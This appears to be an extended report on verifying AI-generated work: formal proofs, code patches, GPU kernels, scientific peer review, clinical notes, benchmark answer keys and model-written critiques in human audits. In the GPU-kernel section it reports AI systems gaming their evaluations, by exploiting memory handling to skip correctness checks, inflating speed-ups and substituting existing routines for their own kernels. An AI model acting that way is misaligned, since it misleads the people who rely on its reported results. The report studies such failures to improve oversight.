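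A computer check establishes that the formal statement is true, but not that it matches what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. If someone used this subtraction to state that two numbers are equal whenever their difference is zero, the formal statement would be false, with 3 and 5 as a counterexample. Lean would correctly accept a disproof, but the disproof would have no bearing on the intended claim.

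This means people no longer have to follow the proof, which may be very long, but they have to read the statement and every definition it depends on. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the OpenAI release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that people still had to do the same check for ten earlier OpenAI results, and that a mathematician also has to judge whether a result matters.

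Kernel checking also doesn't show whether a problem was already solved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs for several Erdős problems and another system, Aristotle, translated them into Lean. One of the problems turned out to have appeared in a Chinese competition in 2012. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) treats model screening, expert review and kernel checking as support for different claims, which shouldn't be counted together as the same kind of success.

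The Erdős screening suggests that checking the statement will matter. Of the 63 technically correct solutions, 50 answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, and Lean would accept any of them if correctly formalized. To catch this, an auditor needs to know how specialists use the terms or what the problem's author was trying to find out.

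## Does running the code help a reviewer catch what automated tests missed?

Few programs come with a formal proof, but a reviewer can run a program, unlike a proof in ordinary language. Tidy layout and confident comments can make faulty code look right, but they don't change its output. Running the code as well as reading it, known as execution-assisted review, therefore adds evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks.

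That evidence covers only the inputs the reviewer tries. If a program fails on a share *q* of all possible inputs, the probability that *n* randomly chosen inputs include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

In the Knight–Leveson experiment, the average program failed on 702 inputs in a million. Running a program with that failure rate on 200 random inputs would expose a failure only about 13% of the time.

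However, reviewers tend to try simple, typical inputs rather than random ones, as the evaluators in the RLHF experiment did. The automated tests have often covered these typical inputs already. If the program handles all of them correctly, *q* is zero among the inputs the reviewer tries, and trying more of them won't help.

### One faulty patch, checked four ways

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a faulty patch, or change to existing code, for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. When a user creates a point from two coordinates, SymPy checks that both are real numbers. It computes each coordinate's imaginary part with a function called *im* and raises an error if the result counts as nonzero. In a mode that leaves expressions unevaluated, the result always counted as nonzero, so SymPy raised an error even for the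 point (1, 2). An AI system's patch for this bug skipped the check in that mode.

A reviewer who only reads the patch may well find it reasonable, because the check was raising false alarms in one mode and the patch turns it off in that mode. But the patch doesn't repair the check. Wang and colleagues compared the patch with the developers' own fix and still couldn't tell whether it was right until they looked up how SymPy defines *im*.

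Rerunning the given tests won't reveal anything new, because the patch has already passed them. New inputs may not help either, because the patched version correctly accepts ordinary points such as (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a reviewer could try a hundred of these without seeing a failure. The patch fails when a coordinate is imaginary. Given the point (i, 1), where i is the square root of −1, SymPy should raise an error, but the patched version creates the point.

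To think of that input, the reviewer has to ask what the check was for, not just whether the reported problem is gone. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a new test can cover more behaviour and still be based on the same misreading of the problem as the faulty patch. A reviewer who took the task to be "no more errors in unevaluated mode" might even try (i, 1), see no error and count that as a success.

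The reviewer can compare the AI's version with the developers' fix, which was written separately. The developers' fix keeps the check but tests whether the imaginary part is definitely nonzero. On (i, 1), it raises an error while the AI's version creates a point, so the reviewer doesn't have to work out the right behaviour alone. But the two versions agree on ordinary points, so the reviewer still has to find an input on which they differ. Most new work has no such reference.

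### Wrong patches that passed

The SymPy problem comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. A coding system reads a report and writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes the tests for that problem. The tests take the place of a model verifier here, so a wrong patch that passes them is a false accept.

Wang and colleagues examined the 877 passing patches from three coding systems. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the original problem. When the team ran all the test files in each project, they found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something. They needed no skill in choosing inputs to catch these errors, because the projects already had the tests.

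To look for subtler differences, the team built a tool called PatchDiff. It gives a language model both the AI's patch and the developers' fix, and prompts it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. PatchDiff found such tests for 260 patches (29.6%), and the full set of developer tests had missed 215 of those.

Looking for a difference seems to work better than trying to exercise as much code as possible. The team compared PatchDiff with two general test-writing tools on 133 patches. PatchDiff exposed a difference in 56 of them, and the other tools in none. The comparison favors PatchDiff, because technical problems meant that one of the other tools produced tests for only three patches and the second for only 40. Still, none of the tests for those 40 patches exposed a difference.

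A patch can differ from the developers' fix without being wrong, so one of the researchers judged 77 of the 260 patches by hand, consulting a colleague about unclear cases. The evidence included the problem report, the test results and both versions of the code.

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: broke something that used to work | 11 |
| Wrong: solved only part of the problem | 6 |
| Wrong: added an unrelated change in behaviour | 3 |
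| Wrong: contained a plain coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

Half of the 22 wrong patches had also passed every developer test, so new inputs and human judgement together caught errors that a large existing test suite had missed. From these figures, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

The estimate leaves out the 51 uncertain cases. If all of them were wrong, the share of wrong patches in the sample would be 95% instead of 29%. The reviewers had a test that showed how the two versions differed, but they still couldn't say whether the AI's version was acceptable. Vague problem reports are probably a large part of the reason, since reviewers can't learn what a program was supposed to do just by running it.

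Other papers also report wrong patches that passed the tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier manual analysis of 251 patches from an agent based on GPT-4, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and examined 100 patches that passed the old tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 47% contained logic errors and 35% were incomplete fixes that handled the main case but not edge cases.

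### Objections that are not bugs

Human reviewers reject many more patches than these rates suggest, but not all their objections concern faulty behaviour. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems in three projects. PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code, and maintainers are the developers who decide which ones to accept. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

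The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved about 68% of them. METR divides each model's approval rate by this baseline, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers approved 34% of its patches. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

That half includes more than bugs, because the maintainers could reject a patch for not solving the problem, for breaking other code or for poor code quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. Only the first two kinds of failure are false accepts by the tests, which were never meant to check style. Poor quality was an important reason for rejection. METR found that Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches approved than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that many problems had shifted from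 failing the tests to poor code quality alone.

METR's study doesn't measure how much running the code helps reviewers, either. The maintainers worked without the projects' tests and other automated checks, and METR told them that the patches had already passed an automated grader. With those tests and checks, they might have found more functional bugs or dropped mistaken objections. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

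### When the tests are at fault

A failed test doesn't prove that the code is wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or description.

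In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In one, the tests imported a function called *get_annotation*, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug, but the tests checked the fixes for three.

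These faults produce false rejects. The audit provides little evidence about false accepts because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark would have faults.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of a harder benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro, allows a limited comparison between people and models. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the models' analysis. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, compared with 200 for the agents and researcher.

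The gap was widest for tests that check too little, which let wrong code through. Engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents and researcher did so in 4.1%. This suggests that people notice missing tests more often than models do, but OpenAI had no independent ground truth, so some of the engineers' extra reports may be mistaken. Neither group looked for weak tests in the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

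Stricter tests are only a partial remedy, because they can reject correct code. *SWE-ABS* found that for 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests it added required behaviour specific to the developers' fix. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) found signs of the same problem in the original tests. On tasks that its judges flagged as too strict, 90% of the failing patches failed only the tests for the new fix and passed those for existing behaviour, compared with 51% on tasks that neither judge flagged. A reviewer who reruns the tests and sees a failure therefore has to read the test as well as the code.

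### The GPU code that seemed a hundred times faster

Sometimes the program that runs the tests is faulty. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

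Outsiders who analysed the kernels could not confirm the speed-ups. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system was exploiting how the evaluation code handled memory. Sakana then acknowledged that this had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

A bug in KernelBench, a popular benchmark for this kind of code, shows how such an exploit can work. *Kevin* (2025) explains that the benchmark ran a trusted reference program immediately before the new kernel, and the kernel could receive the same memory for its output, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the answer, or none of it, would leave the rest in place, so the checker would find a perfect match, and a kernel that did nothing would also run very fast.

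Rerunning such a kernel in the same way would reproduce the false result every time. To expose it, a reviewer has to change the conditions, for example by running the kernel before the reference or by filling the memory with other numbers first. Varying the inputs matters too. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) found kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and notes that the benchmark tested each task on only one input configuration.

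The problem is older than language models. Wu and colleagues describe how Qi and colleagues reran archived patches from early program-repair systems and found that some had never really passed their tests. One of the programs under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter had helped run its own tests.

Reading the code can also expose tricks that running it does not. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists cases in which a model wrote a new kernel but never called it and used an existing routine instead. Comparing outputs doesn't catch this because the output is correct, but a reader who looks for the call to the new kernel will find that it is missing. This fits the railway signalling experiment of the 1990s, in which code readers and testers had trouble with different faults.

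An accurate measurement can still support a misleading claim about speed. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested seven frontier models and found that the reported gains depended heavily on how the PyTorch baseline was set up. A reviewer who runs only the new kernel would learn nothing about that baseline. With the best model, 28% of the kernels also increased peak memory use.

### What people do when they check code

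Most people who run AI-written code don't seem to test it systematically. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) asked scientists who program, almost all in the United States, to describe one recent task and how they decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. They classified 506 accounts, many of which included more than one kind of check.

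| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Inspected a plot | 16.2% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review it | 2.0% |

"Ran the code" often meant little more than seeing that it finished without an error. For debugging tasks, 31 of 88 accounts mentioned no other check. This check catches crashes but would have passed the SymPy patch. Some respondents did much better by testing the code on data for which they already knew the correct output. One made two small data files with obvious right answers, and another used a dataset with a known regression result.

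Respondents' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool and in their own ability to do the task. So an auditor's confidence is probably a poor guide to how thoroughly they checked. Respondents were recalling a single task from 2025, and some may have done checks they didn't mention.

Simply running the code helps least with the errors that are hardest to notice. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who found syntax errors easy to diagnose. They had more trouble with misunderstandings of the task, unconfirmed assumptions and missing edge cases, which often don't cause a crash.

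The person who checks the code may also share the misunderstanding behind it. A developer who wrote an ambiguous request is unlikely to test a reading they hadn't considered. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied changes to public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Among the agent-written changes that projects accepted, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. But for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked for it. Whether agents' work now gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

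*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) suggests that errors of this kind are also harder for students to repair than small slips. The study analysed 2,636 sessions in which 917 students on an introductory course asked a model to write short programs in C. If the model's code was correct, the system usually planted a small bug, such as a loop that started one position too far along, before showing it to the student. Code that was already wrong was left unchanged. Students saw which hidden tests the code had failed, and could then edit the code or revise their request.

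About 90% of students succeeded at the next step when the first faulty code they saw contained a planted bug, compared with 51% when the model had made the error itself. Students who edited the code changed a median of four characters for planted bugs and 24 for the model's own errors. The model's own errors often came from an unclear or mistaken request, and students more often responded to them by rewriting the request.

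Because students knew from the tests that something was wrong, the study measured how well they fixed bugs, not whether they could detect them unaided. The two groups of bugs also differed in more than their origin, since the system planted bugs only after a student's request had produced correct code. Even so, the gap suggests that planting errors could overstate a conditional catch rate, because small slips in otherwise correct code may be much easier for an auditor to catch than the misunderstandings that models produce on their own.

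## Do experts in other fields find different errors from model reviewers?

A psychology paper or a doctor's note has no test suite, and no program can check its argument line by line. A reviewer has to know what the field has established, what its methods can support and what a complete account would contain. Specialists have that knowledge, so they might find faults that models miss. Models might also find others, because they will read long supplements and code files that a busy specialist skips.

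### How far human and model reviews overlap

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human and model reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The referees' reports and the manuscripts they had read were public. Three model reviewers, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, read the same manuscripts with any supplementary files and code, and wrote up to five criticisms per paper. The team split all the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

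| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The best human reviewers made the fewest mistaken criticisms, but more of GPT-5.2's criticisms were worth an author's attention. Part of that lead may come from GPT-5.2's limit of five criticisms, since a reviewer with a limit will tend to drop the minor ones. Human reviewers made nearly nine each on average. The ratings are also somewhat uncertain, since two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct.

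To find out whether people and models raised the same points, Kim and colleagues had another model match criticisms across reviews, and corrected the results for its error rate. A second human referee of the same paper raised about 26% of the first referee's criticisms, and a single model reviewer raised about 27%. Together, the three models raised 46% of all the human criticisms and 59% of those that were correct, significant and well supported. Of the models' criticisms, 26% appeared in no human review, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct.

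Experts find faults that several models miss, though some of the gap comes from the limit of five points per paper. In a later test, GPT-5.4 raised 27% of the strongest human criticisms when it could make five points per paper, and 42% when it could make 15. We can't calculate a conditional catch rate from this study either, because nobody knows how many faults every reviewer missed.

If one expert raises only about a quarter of another's points, an expert auditor's silence on some aspect of a paper is weak evidence that it is sound. A second human referee adds a lot, and more than a second model does. Criticisms from two different models matched about six times as often as criticisms from two people, although short lists of major points probably overlap more than long lists do.

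### Open code and unwritten norms

Some of the differences come from what human and model reviewers read. About three-quarters of the papers came with source code, and the model reviewers often opened it. In a paper about simulating solids with neural networks, GPT-5.2 compared an equation with the code and found that readers couldn't tell which of two versions of the formula the authors had used. No other reviewer of that paper had checked this. The scientist who rated the criticism was impressed, and admitted to not reading code regularly because it takes too long. A specialist could presumably have found the same problem, so this difference comes more from effort than from knowledge.

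The most common weakness in the models' reviews was that they didn't account for what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The rater replied that the collaboration keeps this material at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and that nobody expects authors to release it. The reviews also listed things as missing that were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a study of future air quality in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the manuscript described that correction in an equation and several lines of text.

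In these examples, expert knowledge prevents a false reject, because the expert can see that the objection is mistaken or unimportant. That is useful, but a spot audit mainly needs experts to catch false accepts. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that people resist work that appeals to models for the wrong reasons. In the study, a model wrote machine-learning papers, predicting the results of experiments instead of running them. When model reviewers compared these papers with human-written ones on the same topics, they scored the model-written paper higher 66% of the time and the human-written paper higher 26% of the time. Human annotators did not share this preference. The difference seems to come partly from writing style, which model reviewers rewarded. The main reviewer was DeepSeek-R1, an older model, so the size of the bias may have changed.

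### Planted errors that every system missed

Researchers can measure misses more directly by putting known errors into papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times did not find more errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

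The gain was still smaller than independence would predict. The best systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google missed 29%, 40% and 58% of the errors, and the two commercial tools missed 43% and 70%. If these five systems erred independently, the share that all of them missed would be

0.29 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.43 × 0.70 = 2.0%,

or about two errors. They all missed at least seven.

All seven were omissions, meaning Litvak had deleted something from the paper rather than inserted a mistake. In one case the deleted text included a statement that the authors had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask about this, but no human reviewers took part. Litvak doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so we can't calculate a miss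 rate for omissions. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms, and the two most successful runs produced the most comments.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They gave 12 systems the altered papers and clean copies to measure both detection and false alarms. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%. On astrophysics, the team's own system, Skepthical, caught 71% of the errors, and the next best, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, caught 61%. On machine learning, GPT-5.5 caught 81% and Skepthical 77%, a difference too small to show which was better.

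Misrepresented citations were the hardest errors to catch in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited works, caught 47% of them, while no other system caught more than 27%. On machine-learning papers, three systems that weren't required to retrieve cited works caught 58–60%, apparently because the models had learned that literature well in training. A sentence that reverses a cited paper's conclusion may read well, so a checker needs to know the paper or look it up. An astrophysicist who knows the literature might therefore catch errors that models miss, just as mathematical referees recognised citations to theorems that didn't exist. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test this, since their study had no human reviewers.

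The share of errors caught depends on which ones the experimenter plants, as it did with the bugs planted in code for programming students. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that frontier models caught nearly all of them, and deleting text was one way to make the task harder. But omissions are also hard to catch in a quite different setting.

### Noticing what is absent

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges detect omissions. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a flawed copy. The flawed copy lacked a fact from the consultation in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered statement in the other 202.

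The first test measured how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than a clean copy of the same note, counting ties as half. A judge that guessed would score 0.5. Eight versions of a model judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. In real use, a judge sees one note and has no clean copy for comparison. When tested this way, the version that had done best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the perfect ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

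The likely reason is that an omission leaves no text to check. Two of three commercial scribes the team had audited recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations. A judge can compare that statement with the transcript and find no support for it, but if a note leaves out an allergy, every sentence in it may still be true.

Rewording the instructions and taking repeated votes did not make the judges useful for finding omissions, but changing the task helped. When the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the perfect ones. This was a large improvement, but the judge still missed most omissions. The eight original judges also answered without reasoning first. A judge from another model family, which did reason, flagged about 20% of the omissions with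 few false alarms, though it too was much better at spotting added or altered content. Fox and colleagues' company runs model judges like these, so they have a commercial interest, but their main result is unfavorable to such judges.

Fox and colleagues did not compare the models with people, but they cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of other errors. So people may not share the models' particular weakness with omissions, though the physicians missed most errors of both kinds.

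These figures come from different tasks, but together they suggest roughly what a physician might add. Suppose 100 notes contain omissions and a judge flags 8 of them. If a physician catches 30% of omissions whether or not the judge noticed them, the physician catches about 28 of the 92 that the judge passed, and both miss the other 64. The physician's errors are independent of the judge's in this example, but that doesn't help much when the physician catches so few omissions.

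Clinicians' notes may not be a reliable standard for judging what an AI's note omits. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with the consultation transcripts, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Some of these omissions may be reasonable, since a good note can be brief. But an auditor who compares an AI's note with a clinician's may miss a fact that both left out, and would need to check the transcript to find it.

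### Errors in the experts' own answers

The same problem affects the answer keys that researchers use to grade models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected very difficult questions from subject specialists for *Humanity's Last Exam* and described the answers as unambiguous and easy to verify. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for research, checked the chemistry and biology questions with human reviewers and AI and concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, later did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

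In *HLE-Verified*, a later audit of all 2,500 questions, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined expert review with repeated attempts by several models, and had other experts settle the outcome. They confirmed 668 questions as originally released, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. They were deliberately cautious, so the uncertain questions aren't necessarily wrong. But only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, even though specialists had written and reviewed them all.

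In physics, most of the apparent model errors that experts examined were mistakes in the exam. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, examined the 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong in every attempt. Physicists from the relevant subfields found a faulty question or reference answer in 86 cases, a grading mistake in four, and a real model error in only eight. On one question it kept missing, the model correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers.

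Like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, this audit started from failures, so it could reveal false rejects but not false accepts. In two other collections, the team avoided this limit by checking questions regardless of how the model had answered, and found faults in 30 of 50 questions in one and 21 of 56 in the other. Many of the faults were missing conventions. For example, one magnetism problem didn't define its units of interaction, so two reasonable readings gave energies that differed by a factor of four.

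Experts can also find their own mistakes when a model disagrees with them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, with answers that were hard to guess. At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several wrong. When the physicists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors. After they corrected these, the model was right on 49 of the 50.

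The physicists may not have found these errors without the model, and the model's answer alone would not have persuaded anyone that the experts were wrong. Matching answers would not have prompted anyone to check again, even if both were wrong. Two checkers are unlikely to reach the same complicated number by accident, but some of the physicists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, which makes a shared mistake somewhat more likely.

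### Experts who don't do the checking

Knowledge of a field does not help if the expert never looks at the part that is wrong. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda, 2026) describes a paper by Toda and John Stachurski that contained a faulty proof. Ten referees and advisers at four journals considered the paper, and as far as Toda could tell, none had read the proof. The last journal accepted the paper without changes, and the two economists later published a correction. Toda believes that few referees in economic theory read proofs. This view is based on personal experience, not a survey, but it fits the scientist's remark about not reading code.

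Toda also tested models on a result about asset bubbles that the economist Jean Tirole published in 1985. More than 2,000 works had cited Tirole's paper before Toda and a colleague showed that part of the result was false. The proof assumes that the interest rate must settle at its long-run level when one quantity shrinks to zero, but this doesn't follow. Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and the commercial tool Refine all initially accepted the result, at least in essentials. They acknowledged the gap only when Toda questioned the relevant step. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro identified the problem after only one pointed question and then constructed a valid counterexample.

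For more than 40 years, the published record contained an error that the referees had missed and that models would also have missed. Toda knew where it was beforehand, so the experiment shows that an expert can direct a model to a known flaw, but not that the two would have found it together. In another paper, ChatGPT Pro found the faulty step without a hint, but a correction had been public since 2023 and the model may have seen it in training. Toda concludes that a competent person working with a frontier model would probably do better than a typical referee who doesn't read the proofs. This is plausible, but outperforming such a referee is a low standard.

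For an audit, the probability that an expert catches an error is

P(expert examines the faulty part) × P(expert catches the error, having examined it).

An expert who catches 80% of the faulty proofs they read, but reads only one proof in ten, catches 8% of all faulty proofs. A study that requires experts to examine every item measures only how often they catch errors in what they read, so its catch rate will be too high for an audit in which they skip the proofs, the code or the cited papers. To estimate how often auditors read this material, the organisers would have to record which items they opened.

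## Do model-written critiques and debates cost auditors their independence?

Language models can write critiques, or lists of suspected problems, for code, proofs and papers. A critique might get an expert auditor to read a faulty section they would otherwise have skipped. If the critique is good, the auditor doesn't have to search for the fault and only has to check a specific claim about a specific place, which is easier.

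A critique can also make the audit less independent. An auditor with limited time will probably spend more of it where the model looked, and so be less likely to find what the model overlooked. The auditor may also believe a plausible but false criticism and reject a correct output because of it.

### How many faults must the critic flag?

Suppose an auditor working alone catches 50% of faults. With a critique, the auditor catches 80% of the faults it flags but only 30% of the others. If the critic flags a share *s* of all faults, the auditor's catch rate is

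0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.5s.

The auditor's overall catch rate is higher than 50% only if the critic flags more than 40% of the faults. More generally, if a critique adds G percentage points to the catch rate on flagged faults and takes L points off the rate on unflagged ones, the critic must flag more than L/(G + L) of the faults to raise the overall rate. In Litvak's planted-error test, the best model reviewer flagged 71% and the worst 30%, so the best would raise this auditor's catch rate and the worst would lower it.

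A spot audit needs a different *s*, the share of the verifier's false accepts that the critic flags. If the critic resembles the verifier, most of the faults it can detect are in outputs the verifier has already rejected. In the invented figures below, the critic flags 66% of all faults but only 20% of those the verifier missed.

| | Faults | Critic flags | Auditor catches alone | Auditor catches with critique |
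|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier rejects | 70 | 60 | 35 | 51 |
| Verifier accepts | 30 | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 50 | 63 |

The critique raises the auditor's overall catch rate from 50% to 63% but lowers the conditional catch rate from 50% to 40%. A researcher who measured only the overall rate would recommend the critique, even though it makes this audit worse. If the critic flagged none of the verifier's false accepts, the conditional rate would fall to 30%.

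A critic that differs from the verifier could do much better. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 missed 29 errors, and the other systems together caught 22 of them (76%), well above the 40% threshold. But an auditor would have to read the combined output of several systems, including an unknown number of false criticisms.

### The first critique experiments

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested model-written critiques of short summaries that answered a question about a passage, such as what a story's setting was. The researchers worked at OpenAI, which hoped models could help people judge outputs that were becoming hard to check. People had to list as many faults in each summary as they could. Some also saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click.

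People who saw a model's critiques listed about 50% more faults than people working unaided. They took about as many faults from the model as unaided people found in total, so they must have added only about half as many of their own. Some of that drop is harmless, because the model had already listed faults they would have raised themselves.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether people were adopting false criticisms by using deliberately misleading summaries. The writer of each summary recorded the intended flaw and later judged the criticisms. Unaided people found the intended flaw 27% of the time, and assisted people found it 45% of the time. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, at 73% without help and 71% with it. But assisted people made more criticisms, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

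In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on programs that ChatGPT had written. They tested it on bugs that contractors had inserted by hand and on naturally occurring bugs in answers that a human rater had already marked down for a clear fault.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. On the natural bugs, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but they also reported more invented bugs and trivial complaints. These teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, but they invented fewer bugs. The contractors often deleted the model's comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. So they seem to have mainly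 filtered the model's list, which reduces false criticisms but does little to catch faults the model missed.

The natural bugs can't show whether critiques help with errors that people usually miss, because a person had already caught every one of them. In a more relevant test from the same study, the team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without critiques rated only 6% similarly badly.

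People had evidently missed real faults that a model could point out. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group and some reviewers may have accepted false criticisms.

### Where reviewers look

An experiment with professional developers measured the loss of attention more directly. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in small Java and Python programs, mostly problems of structure or documentation rather than wrong behaviour. Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews, a third of them alone and another third starting from a review by ChatGPT.

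The median review reported 50% of the planted faults in both conditions, even though ChatGPT's reviews had listed an average of 42% of them. Developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points. If they also kept 89% of the planted faults it had listed, they found only about 22% of the ones it had missed. That estimate is rough because it combines a median with averages. The faults ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find, so misdirected attention may not explain the whole shortfall.

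Developers working alone also commented on more lines of code across all their reviews, 484 different lines compared with 371 when they started from ChatGPT's review. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both conditions, so the gap came mostly from assisted reviewers commenting on the same lines as one another. Assisted reviewers also reported more minor problems and saved no time.

In the remaining third of the reviews, developers received a list of every planted fault, were told that a model had written it, and kept nearly all of it. Reviewers working independently could not add to a complete list, but nobody running an audit can know that a list is complete.

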